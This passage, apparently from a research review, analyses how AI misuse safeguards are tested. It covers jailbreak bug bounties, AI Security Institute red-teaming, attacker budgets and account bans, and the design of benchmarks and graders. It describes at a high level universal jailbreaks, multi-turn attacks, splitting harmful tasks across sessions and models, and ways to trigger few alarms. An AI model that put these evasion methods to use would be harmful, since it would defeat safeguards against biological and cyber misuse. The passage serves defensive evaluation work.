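Live tests also expose faults outside the models. One report in the earlier bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced the result to an error in its own software. A test of the filter alone would have missed the error, because the filter correctly flagged the answers but the system kept sending text for up to 128 tokens, or about a paragraph.

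Anthropic names two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters and then fix the weaknesses those users had found.

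This kind of follow-up would probably hinder most of the participants, who set off many alarms while experimenting, but it would do less against a covert adversary who set off few.

### Newer filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four later versions of the filters. Bounty hunters again had to find one method that worked on all the questions, this time eight, and the maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

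| Filters | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Passed on all eight | Reported hours to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 (average for the 4) |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 (for the 1) |
| The combined filter with a cheaper first screen | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 (average for the 5) |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

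The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. Measured per query, they found high-risk vulnerabilities 73% less often than in the oldest system. But the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turned up at random, the probability of finding one or none would be

e⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

The same calculation gives about a 21% chance that the combined filter's result was luck. Anthropic's claim that this filter cut successful jailbreaks by more than half therefore depends on very few events. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions, so testers may have had less reason to report partial successes.

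The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the third system in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that nobody wins is fairly weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

The query counts can also leave out covert attacks. Anthropic gave testers free access to the model, and some people may have used it for other work. To exclude them, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose requests the filters refused more than 5% of the time. This rule would also exclude the queries of a tester who split tasks so carefully that the filters almost never reacted, though any successful attack she reported would still count.

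Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. One attack on the oldest system lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference suggests that someone could develop an attack that reduces the model's performance even less.

Anthropic has since made the bounty permanent. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak on a set of biology questions. An earlier round in May 2025 offered up to $25,000, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

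### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's bounties define success more narrowly. The first offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. The prompt had to work in a new conversation with no history. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts could win $10,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes, but the winning prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. Testing began in September 2025.

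OpenAI reduced the number of questions to five for its GPT-5.5 bounty in April 2026. The bounty covered only the version of the model in the Codex Desktop programming app, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. OpenAI still required a clean chat, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026).

In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Testers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement doesn't mention whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

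The ban on triggering moderation brings OpenAI's criterion closer to a covert adversary's aim. But requiring one prompt in one new chat excludes most ways of splitting a task, including the pupil's method of assembling her essay from an outline and sample paragraphs.

### Is a universal jailbreak the right target?

Sharma and colleagues chose this target because they were most worried about people without scientific training. Such a person would need detailed help with nearly every step of a long technical process and couldn't tell whether the answers were correct. A universal jailbreak would meet all of these needs, but a trick that worked on one question in ten would not.

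Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed by this criterion. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

Who is right depends on what the attacker already knows. A trained chemist might need answers to only two or three questions. In Anthropic's first bounty, four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 passed on the easiest. An attacker whose questions resembled the easier ones would therefore have had a much better chance of success than the headline result suggests.

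Sharma and colleagues' definition covers any prompting approach, including an automated one, so a program that splits up every question in a field could qualify. Some of their testers tried splitting tasks into harmless-looking parts. But the grader compared each submitted output with a full answer from an unguarded model, so a single piece of a split-up answer would probably score too low to pass.

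Sharma and colleagues found that many of the most successful reports in that bounty exploited the grading more than they defeated the filters. Some testers reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points by covering so much. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than those of the unguarded model.

That may be true, but a decomposition attack tries to get relevant facts through harmless questions. Sharma and colleagues also concede that their grading did not reliably separate general knowledge from information an attacker could act on. Some of the reports may therefore have been partial successes for the attacker, but we can't tell from the scores how many.

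The research nonprofit FAR.AI uses a different threshold, calling a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI describes the attacks as basic, so the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show resistance to known techniques but not to new ones an expert might invent.

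The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a scale to replace such thresholds for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft that gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, for how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The gain in ability matters most, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if existing tools would serve the attacker just as well.

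That comparison resembles misuse uplift, and it would give Willison's partial jailbreaks some credit. It also suits split-up tasks better than a single-prompt rule does, because the draft rates what the attacker can do afterwards. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

### Expert time at the AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to defeat a product's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing, according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards.

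The time needed to bypass safeguards has risen in some cases. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to get the earlier system to answer biological misuse requests, using a weakness that was already public. With the later system, the expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long by the institute's estimate, and had to develop a new jailbreak.

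This is encouraging, but it compares only two systems. Much of the increase is due to the known weakness in the earlier system, since an expert starting from scratch would surely have needed more than ten minutes. The institute also cautions that the test measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

Safeguards outside biology were much weaker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the institute's red-team leader, gave an example in which a jailbreak took five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful requests. He also said that open models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals cheaply and switch off any filters.

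More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on science questions explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company put into its safeguards. An attacker who splits a task between models can send each part to the product with the weakest safeguards on that subject.

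In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which an agent worked over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

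Six hours is far more than the ten minutes in Davies's example of requests outside biology. This may mean that cyber safeguards have improved, although the products and requests differed.

GPT-5.6, the next model, did no better. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the institute's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working during long tasks in which the model used tools, and apparently did not make it worse at hacking. OpenAI says it fixed the attacks it had received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

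FAR.AI's failure to find any universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict this. OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks by the time the model came out. FAR.AI also mostly recombined published techniques, while the institute's experts could develop attacks for this model. A company that could cite only the FAR.AI result would seem to have much stronger safeguards than the institute found.

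### Guidance for companies

The institute has also published advice on how companies should evaluate their safeguards. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the company assumes about those attackers.
2. List the planned safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they work, partly from outside testers or reviewers.
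4. Plan regular retests, because attackers develop new methods.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and let outsiders review the reasoning.

A further publication, AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, works through an example of such a justification.

The institute's list of safeguards includes system safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, which stop a user from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, which presumably include identity checks and account bans, keep an attacker out of the system entirely. Maintenance safeguards keep both kinds effective over time.

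A universal jailbreak mainly tests system safeguards. A company that relies on bans to stop people who split up tasks would therefore need separate evidence that its bans work. It would also have to state its assumptions about the attacker, such as how many accounts they have.

### Sessions, accounts and bans

The published results contain little evidence of this kind. In Anthropic's first bounty, testers had two months to use any technique, including splitting tasks and starting new conversations. But their scores depended only on the answers they submitted, regardless of how many alarms they had set off.

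The times reported for the institute's experts have the same limitation, because they measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, not how long an ordinary account could keep searching before being shut down. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of the institute's experts testing a chatbot that had refused to help with a biological weapon. They used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. A company that monitored its accounts would have a good chance of noticing a member of the public who did this.

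Only some programmes explicitly include monitoring. Anthropic lists testing its monitoring systems among the aims of its current bounty. According to its description of its safeguards, Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations to find jailbreaks, and pays outside companies to look for them on public forums and black markets. OpenAI's bounties require that the winning attempt not trigger moderation, but an attacker could have triggered it many times while practising. OpenAI's multi-attempt test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't measure detection during practice either, because it left out the production safeguards.

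Even a bounty that includes monitoring is a poor test of account bans if the company knows who the testers are. Anthropic's testers must register with an email address from HackerOne and use a version of the model reserved for red-teaming. Anthropic can check whether its monitors flag the testers, but it has little reason to ban them, and they have no reason to come back under new accounts.

Outsiders can't easily fill in the missing details. Anthropic's current rules forbid testers from publishing the questions, information about the filters, or any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. This secrecy is sensible because a published jailbreak would help real attackers, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the attacks on a different product or checking whether the questions were hard enough.

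How a company selects testers also limits what it can conclude. Anthropic chose people partly for their ethical judgement, and OpenAI for their experience in red-teaming, security or biology. These groups probably include better jailbreakers than most criminals, but few people who have practised hiding from a provider for months. A bounty could attract people with that skill by giving testers ordinary accounts that the company can ban, and paying only for tasks they finish before they run out of accounts.

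## How large an attacker budget to assume

Every test assumes some attacker budget, though few explain their choice. For example, a bounty that pays testers only for what they finish before their accounts run out has to set the number of accounts. The budget includes queries, time, money, accounts, skill, other models, and feedback from the safeguard, such as refusals and warnings.

These resources can partly substitute for one another. A program that rewords requests makes up for a lack of skill. Feedback saves queries, because an attacker who learns which piece failed has to change only that piece.

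| Evaluation | Queries or time | Who or what attacks | Feedback during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ, by Li and colleagues | 30 minutes per tester, up to three testers per behaviour, no limit on turns | Experienced people | The model's replies |
| MT-JailBench, by Zhang and colleagues | At most 10 messages to the model in one setting and 50 in another | Automated attacks | Replies and a grader's verdict |
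| BSD, by Brown and colleagues | 12 calls to the strong model per task | A weak model | Replies, but the splitting attack writes its queries in advance |
| DecompBench, by Kothamasu and colleagues | 3 to 9 subtasks, one try at each | GPT-4o | None |
| FragBench, by Mehta and colleagues | Ten rounds of revision, three candidate rewrites per refused fragment | A language model, with repairs by hand | The judge's verdict and reasons |
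| CSTM-Bench, by Azarafrooz | About four attack messages per scenario | Scripted messages | One rewording of flagged sessions |

None of the six charges the attacker for an account. Even in DecompBench, new accounts are free.

FragBench's ten rounds also give the attacker a larger budget than they appear to. A typical campaign has about 11 fragments, so the attacker could try more than 300 rewrites if the judge kept refusing all of them. These attempts are made against the researchers' judge, so no provider can notice them. A real attacker could rehearse this way on a downloaded guard model, but not on a provider's private filter.

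Mehta and colleagues spent only about $5,000 on computing for the whole project, or roughly $2 for each of the 2,400 versions of their campaigns, not counting their own labour.

The word "attempt" has no fixed meaning. *TRACE* (2026) lists the budgets of several published multi-turn attacks. One runs three conversations of up to seven turns each, another runs three of up to ten turns each, and a third makes up to six attempts in sequence and stops when one succeeds.

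### Repeated attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 46% after twelve attempts and 92% after fifty. Two teams could therefore test the same attack on the same model and report success rates of 5% and 92%, if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed fifty.

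Published comparisons have made this mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack generated 392 answers to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for grading, while the rival generated only one. If each answer has even a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

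Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each, without a jailbreak. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model with about fifty tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, and some of the requests were not really harmful, so the 83% is poor evidence of danger. But the result suggests that researchers who give a jailbreak fifty tries should compare it with fifty tries of the plain request.

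Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the attacker makes twelve attempts at each. If every task has a 5% chance of success per attempt, the attacker will complete about 46 of them. If five tasks always succeed and 95 never do, the average success rate is still 5%, but the attacker will complete only those five.

Actual test sets lie in between. In the earlier study, 31% of the plain requests succeeded on the first try. If every request had the same 31% chance, practically all would have succeeded within fifty tries, but 17% did not. This is only a rough check because the two studies used different settings.

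Attempts also affect one another, because an attacker can learn from refusals or lose their account. Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader marks 2% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, a task on which all twelve attempts fail still has a 22% chance of being counted as a success.

It is hard to tell from averages whether later attempts are less likely to succeed. *PsychoPass* (2026) reports on 7,525 automated conversations of up to eight turns. About 70% of the attacks succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average. A 14% chance of success at every turn would produce the same success rate and an average of 3.7 turns, so the 3.3 average is only mild evidence that later turns helped less. It does not show that an attacker who has not succeeded by the fourth turn should give up.

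### A curve instead of one number

Testers could avoid most of these problems by reporting success at every budget up to their limit:

S(b) = (number of tasks first completed with budget b or less) / (number of tasks)

To draw this curve, evaluators need to record during the test how much of its budget the attacker had used when it first completed each task, and which tasks it never completed. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a comparison afterwards unless the original logs were very detailed.

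Zhang and colleagues' results show that the most successful attack can change with the attacker's budget. With up to 50 messages to GPT-5, an attack called CoA succeeded most often, at 81%, followed by one called FITD at 71%. With at most ten messages and no restarts, CoA fell to 46% and FITD only to 65%. A third attack, Crescendo, scored about 24% under both budgets. A developer who tested only at 50 messages would conclude that CoA was the main threat, but a provider that closed accounts quickly would have more reason to worry about FITD.

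These rates come from each attack's own grader, and FITD's grader was especially lenient. The changes within each attack are therefore more reliable than the ranking of the attacks.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues plotted success against the number of complete runs. One way of writing the attacker's messages reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while another improved gradually and ended at about the same level. If the test had stopped after two runs, the first would have looked clearly better.

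Each resource needs its own curve because an attack that uses few queries may take an expert a week to prepare, and one that uses thousands of queries may cost a few dollars.

### Conversations and single attempts at equal budget

The number of attempts also matters when testing the claim that multi-turn attacks are stronger than single-turn ones. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that if a conversation counts as a success when any of its N turns works, researchers should compare it with a single-turn attacker who gets N attempts. It grades only the last turn, so each conversation gets one chance. That is fair for comparing attack methods, but it would understate the risk to a provider, because harmful help at turn three is still harmful if the model refuses at turn five.

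Many comparisons don't follow this rule. Song and colleagues compare one conversation of up to six turns with one single-turn prompt, and *AutoAdv* similarly compares five turns with one.

BSD gave every method the same budget of twelve calls. Crescendo, the only multi-turn jailbreak tested, did worse than a single-turn method called Adversarial Reasoning on six of seven models, by 26 percentage points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 3 to 13 points on the other five. It did better by 2 points on o3-mini. With only 50 questions, several of these gaps could be due to chance, but the results give no sign of a general multi-turn advantage.

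*David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trained one agent to manipulate another, also found little difference. The multi-turn attacker's success rate peaked at 77% on the hardest tasks, and a single-turn attacker that could write longer messages peaked at 73%.

Some attacks seem to need several turns. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed nearly equal numbers of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on agents that can make payments. In one category of attack, the multi-turn replays caused 112 unauthorised transfers and the single-turn replays caused one, out of about 2,180 replays each. In the next most successful category, the counts were 13 and 5, out of more than 17,000 each. An overall average would have made the success of one technique look like a general advantage of using several turns. Even this comparison somewhat favours the multi-turn attacks, because each multi-turn replay uses more messages.

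On this evidence, much of the reported multi-turn advantage comes from extra attempts. The same isn't true of splitting a task across separate sessions. On GPT-5, the best jailbreak in BSD scored 18.7% with twelve calls, compared with 50.6% for splitting. Avoiding refusal helped more on that model than eleven extra attempts to overcome it, but the two approaches scored much closer together on most other models.

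### What an account costs

If a provider never closes accounts, an extra query costs an attacker almost nothing. With bans, each query also carries a risk of losing the account. Suppose he needs n answers, and each query has a probability d of getting his account closed before he receives the answer. If a new account costs c, and he buys one after each ban and repeats the query, his expected spending on accounts is

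c × (1 + nd / (1 − d))

A project with 50 questions would need 600 answers at twelve queries per question, as in BSD. The table uses two invented prices: $20 for an account that requires only an email address and a small payment, and $500 for one that requires passing an identity check under a false name.

| Chance of a ban per query | Accounts needed, on average | Cost at $20 each | Cost at $500 each |
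|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.2 | $44 | $1,100 |
| 2% | 13.2 | $265 | $6,600 |
| 10% | 67.7 | $1,350 | $33,800 |

Bans and identity checks make the project expensive only when combined. If an account costs $20, an attacker facing even a 10% chance of a ban per query spends less on accounts than many people spend on a laptop. If an account costs $500 but detection is weak, the attacker needs only about two accounts.

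Small tasks still require few accounts, however. An attacker who needs only twelve answers and faces a 2% risk of losing his account on each query has a 78% chance of finishing before that happens.

The repeated-attempt formula also applies to honest users. If a provider closed an account after one flag, and each harmless query had a 0.1% chance of being flagged, an honest user would have a 45% chance of losing her account within 600 queries. Providers therefore have to wait for repeated flags, which also lets attackers keep their accounts longer. If a ban took three flags, the attacker would need roughly a third as many replacement accounts.

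The example assumes that the price and the risk stay constant, but a provider that recognised the attacker's payment card or device would close his next account sooner. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could use banks' identity checks to establish who is behind an account. But an attacker who sends fewer queries from each account gives its monitor less evidence, which lowers d. A test with real bans would have to measure both effects.

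### From red-team effort to estimated risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn such costs into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer and follows the five steps recommended by the AI Security Institute, where several of them work.

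The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get answers by any method they choose. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The results give a curve for each tester that plots requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards.

Real bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so the developer measures their effect separately. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer lets her keep her account but tells her and adds time to her score. To estimate that time, a second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team can't try.

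The next step is to shift the attacker's progress by this delay:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests an attacker has had answered, Q is the number he would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time he needs to evade safeguards for all r requests. p_pre is his probability of causing the harm after a given time without safeguards, and p_post is the same probability with them. With safeguards, he reaches the same probability later, by E(r).

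Some attackers will give up before then. The expected yearly damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and subtracts R without any assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the difference uplift, but it measures expected damage, unlike the success rates in BSD. Their printed formula for the case without an assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one, evidently by mistake, since they define a separate curve for it.

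Suppose 200 pupils a year want a chatbot to write an essay for them. Without safeguards, a pupil who spends three hours has an 80% chance of getting an acceptable essay, and half of the pupils would spend that long, so the chatbot produces 80 essays. If safeguards raise the time needed for the same chance to nine hours, and only one pupil in ten would spend that long, the number falls to 16. If ten pupils would have managed to cheat without the chatbot, it adds 70 essays without safeguards and six with them.

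The calculation continues after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses. The developer keeps red teaming and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared and the estimated risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a correction within a month would have been in time. The three-month figure comes from example parameters, not measurements.

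### Who attacks, and how hard do they try?

The safety case covers only novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. It does not cover attackers like the state-sponsored group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. The developer must separately argue that the assistant adds no serious risk in any other way, which would be hard for a model that can help with hacking.

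Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their calculation and admit that some are false, though they believe a developer can make all of them conservative. One of the weakest is that attempts are independent. If one attacker publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls to almost nothing for everyone who finds it. The red team may therefore search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as attackers would. But the calculation fixes the number of attempts per year, and a jailbreak that anyone can copy would probably attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

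Another assumption is that the attacker makes the same requests, in the same order, as he would to an unprotected assistant. Someone who splits up a task sends different requests, and more of them. The evaluation can still cover this attacker, since testers may send any input that gets them the required information. But that requires a red team that is good at splitting tasks and has a suitable weak model, and the second team's estimates must reflect how rarely split-up requests set off an alarm.

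The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants a fixed number of answers per day and gains nothing from more. In the example, experts judge that a novice can't use more than three a day. That limit is plausible for someone doing slow laboratory work, but not for someone running a program that sends thousands of queries.

The formulas count only time, so the price of a $500 identity has to be converted into hours, and the result would be very different for a student and a wealthy criminal. The developer's safeguards also include reporting the worst users to the police, but the risk of arrest is hard to convert into hours.

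Clymer and colleagues require red-team members who are more competent on average than the novices, have at least equal resources, and own no shares in the company. Members must also be offered large rewards for success that encourage them to avoid bans. These conditions are sensible, and few published tests meet all of them. However, if attackers share methods, the most skilled attacker matters more than the average one, so a red team that is only better than the average novice could underestimate the risk.

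They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and think it is still better than none. That seems right as long as nobody treats the final number as a measurement. Its main benefit is that an outsider who doubts the $30,000 or the two weeks can replace either figure and see how much the result changes.

### Generous or modest?

The main argument for a generous budget is that it comes closer to the worst case. If skilled people with months of time and plenty of money can't defeat a safeguard, weaker attackers probably can't either. Li and colleagues argue similarly for including attacks that use a model's internals, which their human testers could not use. They think developers should test defences for critical uses against stronger threats than they expect to face. A generous budget also allows for methods that are expensive today but will be cheap once someone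 has automated them.

A test with an unlimited budget and a yes-or-no result would reveal very little. Every system the AI Security Institute tested would fail, whether its safeguards had lasted ten minutes or seven hours. When a well-funded red team finds nothing, the result puts an upper limit on the estimated risk only for the kinds of attack the team tried.

A modest budget fits the attackers a provider is most likely to face. Livelsberger apparently did not try to disguise his questions to ChatGPT, and many people who misuse a chatbot will give up after a few refusals. Protection against a foreign intelligence service may require identity checks and strict bans that burden millions of honest users. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations with too many pessimistic assumptions risk "crying wolf".

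The right budget depends mostly on how the harm is distributed. If a single success could kill thousands of people, rare, determined attackers account for most of the expected damage, and the assumed budget should match theirs. With fraud or harassment, the damage comes from many small successes, so a typical attacker's budget is more informative. A curve of success rate against budget can serve both purposes, because a reader can look up the rate for an attacker with one account and a weekend, or with fifty accounts and three months. None of the evaluations in the first table provides a curve of success rate against number of accounts, even though a provider can directly influence what an account costs.

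## Which tasks to choose and what to count as success

At any budget, the success rate also depends on which tasks the test uses and what counts as completing one. The table compares these choices in five of the evaluations.

| Evaluation | Task source | Evidence of harmfulness | Difficulty check | Success criterion | Benign controls | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ, by Li and colleagues | HarmBench behaviours | HarmBench's own selection | None | People and GPT-4o judge an answer harmful | None | Public, without many sensitive conversations |
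| BSD, by Brown and colleagues | GPT-4.1's rewrites of WMDP questions | Claude refuses them | Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B fail | Correct multiple-choice answer | Pieces of WMDP questions | Restricted |
| DecompBench, by Kothamasu and colleagues | 101 hand-written outlines | The researchers' judgement, supported by high refusal rates | Llama 3.1 8B without refusals fails | Every checkpoint passed | None | Open link, with gated access promised |
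| FragBench, by Mehta and colleagues | Reports of 24 incidents | The reports | None | A model judges a sandboxed run complete | Synthetic sessions | Public and gated parts |
| Monitoring benchmark, by Pramod and colleagues | DecomposedHarm, based on AgentHarm | AgentHarm's hand-written malicious tasks | None | First flag inside the harm window | Synthetic conversations and refusals | Full release planned |

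BSD is the only one of the five with both a difficulty check and benign controls, but it has only 50 biology questions.

### Hard, refused, realistic and safe to publish

Ideally, a task is too hard for weak models, is refused by strong ones, matches what real attackers want, and is safe to publish. These aims conflict because the answer key to a realistic, dangerous and hard question is itself hazardous.

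Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, prioritized safe publication when choosing the 313 prompts in their benchmark, StrongREJECT. Major providers forbid these prompts and their models refuse them, but someone with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, so publishing a model's answers would help an attacker little. The prompts are therefore unsuitable for measuring misuse uplift, since an attacker could use a search engine instead. This would be a flaw in a test of split-up tasks, but it isn't one in StrongREJECT, which compares jailbreaks.

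Older prompt collections had worse problems. In one popular set, 24 of the 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. Another set asks about marijuana edibles, which GPT-4 readily discusses. A third asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model presumably doesn't have, so evaluators could mistake its lack of knowledge for good safeguards.

A refusal is only weak evidence that a task is harmful. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to reword grade-school maths problems so that they mentioned topics such as bombs or drug trafficking. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems, although solving them required only arithmetic. That figure overstates how easily the model refuses, because the team tried up to five topics per problem, stopping when the model refused. But the BSD team also selected questions that Claude refused,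 so some of its questions may sound more dangerous than they are.

Refusals also vary between models. Claude 3 Opus refused every undivided flawed-code task that Jones and colleagues gave it, but Brown and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not refuse the example tasks in the Jones paper. Judgements by subject experts would be better evidence of harm than any one model's refusal, though they would cost more.

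Tasks based on incident reports, like those in FragBench, are the most realistic. However, the reports describe what attackers did with the models available at the time, and a weak open model may now be able to do the same work.

Testers can also forbid a harmless task. Nikolić and colleagues instructed or trained Llama models to refuse maths or biology questions, then measured how well jailbreaks got around the ban. The answers are easy to check and safe to publish. To test split-up tasks this way, a tester could forbid a strong model to solve difficult maths problems and let an attacker use a weaker model to divide them. This would work well for measuring how much the strong model's answers to the pieces help the attacker. It would be a poor test of a provider's filters and account monitoring, because they are designed to detect real hazards.

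### Weak-model baselines go out of date

Uplift can't exceed the share of tasks that the weak model fails:

U ≤ 1 − P(W)

On BSD, GPT-5 raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by roughly 20 percentage points but gave Qwen3-235B no uplift. Qwen3-235B scores 73% alone, so no strong model could add more than 27 points.

The decline is somewhat uneven. Kimi K2, another large open model, scored about 50% alone and 76% with GPT-5, though refusals lowered its score alone. Brown and colleagues also spent less time tuning the attack for the larger models and expect it could do better. Still, 20 points is clearly too high an estimate for an attacker who can run the best of these models.

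DecompBench's difficulty check, which used only Llama 3.1 8B, has the same problem. GLM-5.3 completed about seven of the 26 undivided tasks it did not refuse, so an attacker who removed its refusals could probably do many of the tasks without splitting them or using a closed model.

Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models were at least six months behind closed ones, and note that the gap was closing. More recently, DecompBench found that, of the split tasks each agent did not refuse, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 58%, GLM-5.3 56% and Claude Opus 5 50%. GLM-5.3, the open model, was therefore about as capable as the two closed ones on this kind of office work. The gap may be much larger in advanced biology or hacking, where misuse could be more dangerous.

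Small baselines may still be worth using. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters per token, far more than most home computers could handle, although an attacker could rent the hardware. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. A 7B model may represent that person reasonably well, even if it poorly represents the best tool they could download.

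Researchers could report uplift for both a small model and the strongest open model they can run without refusals, and give the test date. They would also need to repeat the difficulty check as better open models appear. Repeating it could quickly use up a benchmark as small as BSD.

### From "did not refuse" to real-world harm

Misuse tests vary widely in how strong their success criteria are. The table applies these criteria, from weakest to strongest, to the pupil who wants a forbidden essay.

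| Criterion | What counts as success | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | The chatbot writes something | Whether the text is any use |
| A grader's score | A grader finds the essay specific and convincing | Errors the grader doesn't notice |
| A correct answer | The chatbot gives the right causes and dates | Whether she can turn them into an essay |
| An executed result | A complete essay is in her folder | Obstacles outside the test, such as a suspicious teacher |
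| Real-world harm | She gets credit for work she did not do | Attempts that failed by luck, and how much the chatbot contributed |

Counting non-refusals as successes can be badly misleading. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The full answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They then had five people rate 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that searched for refusal phrases overestimated the average rating by 0.48. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one.

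StrongREJECT's own grader is a language model that scores each answer like this:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

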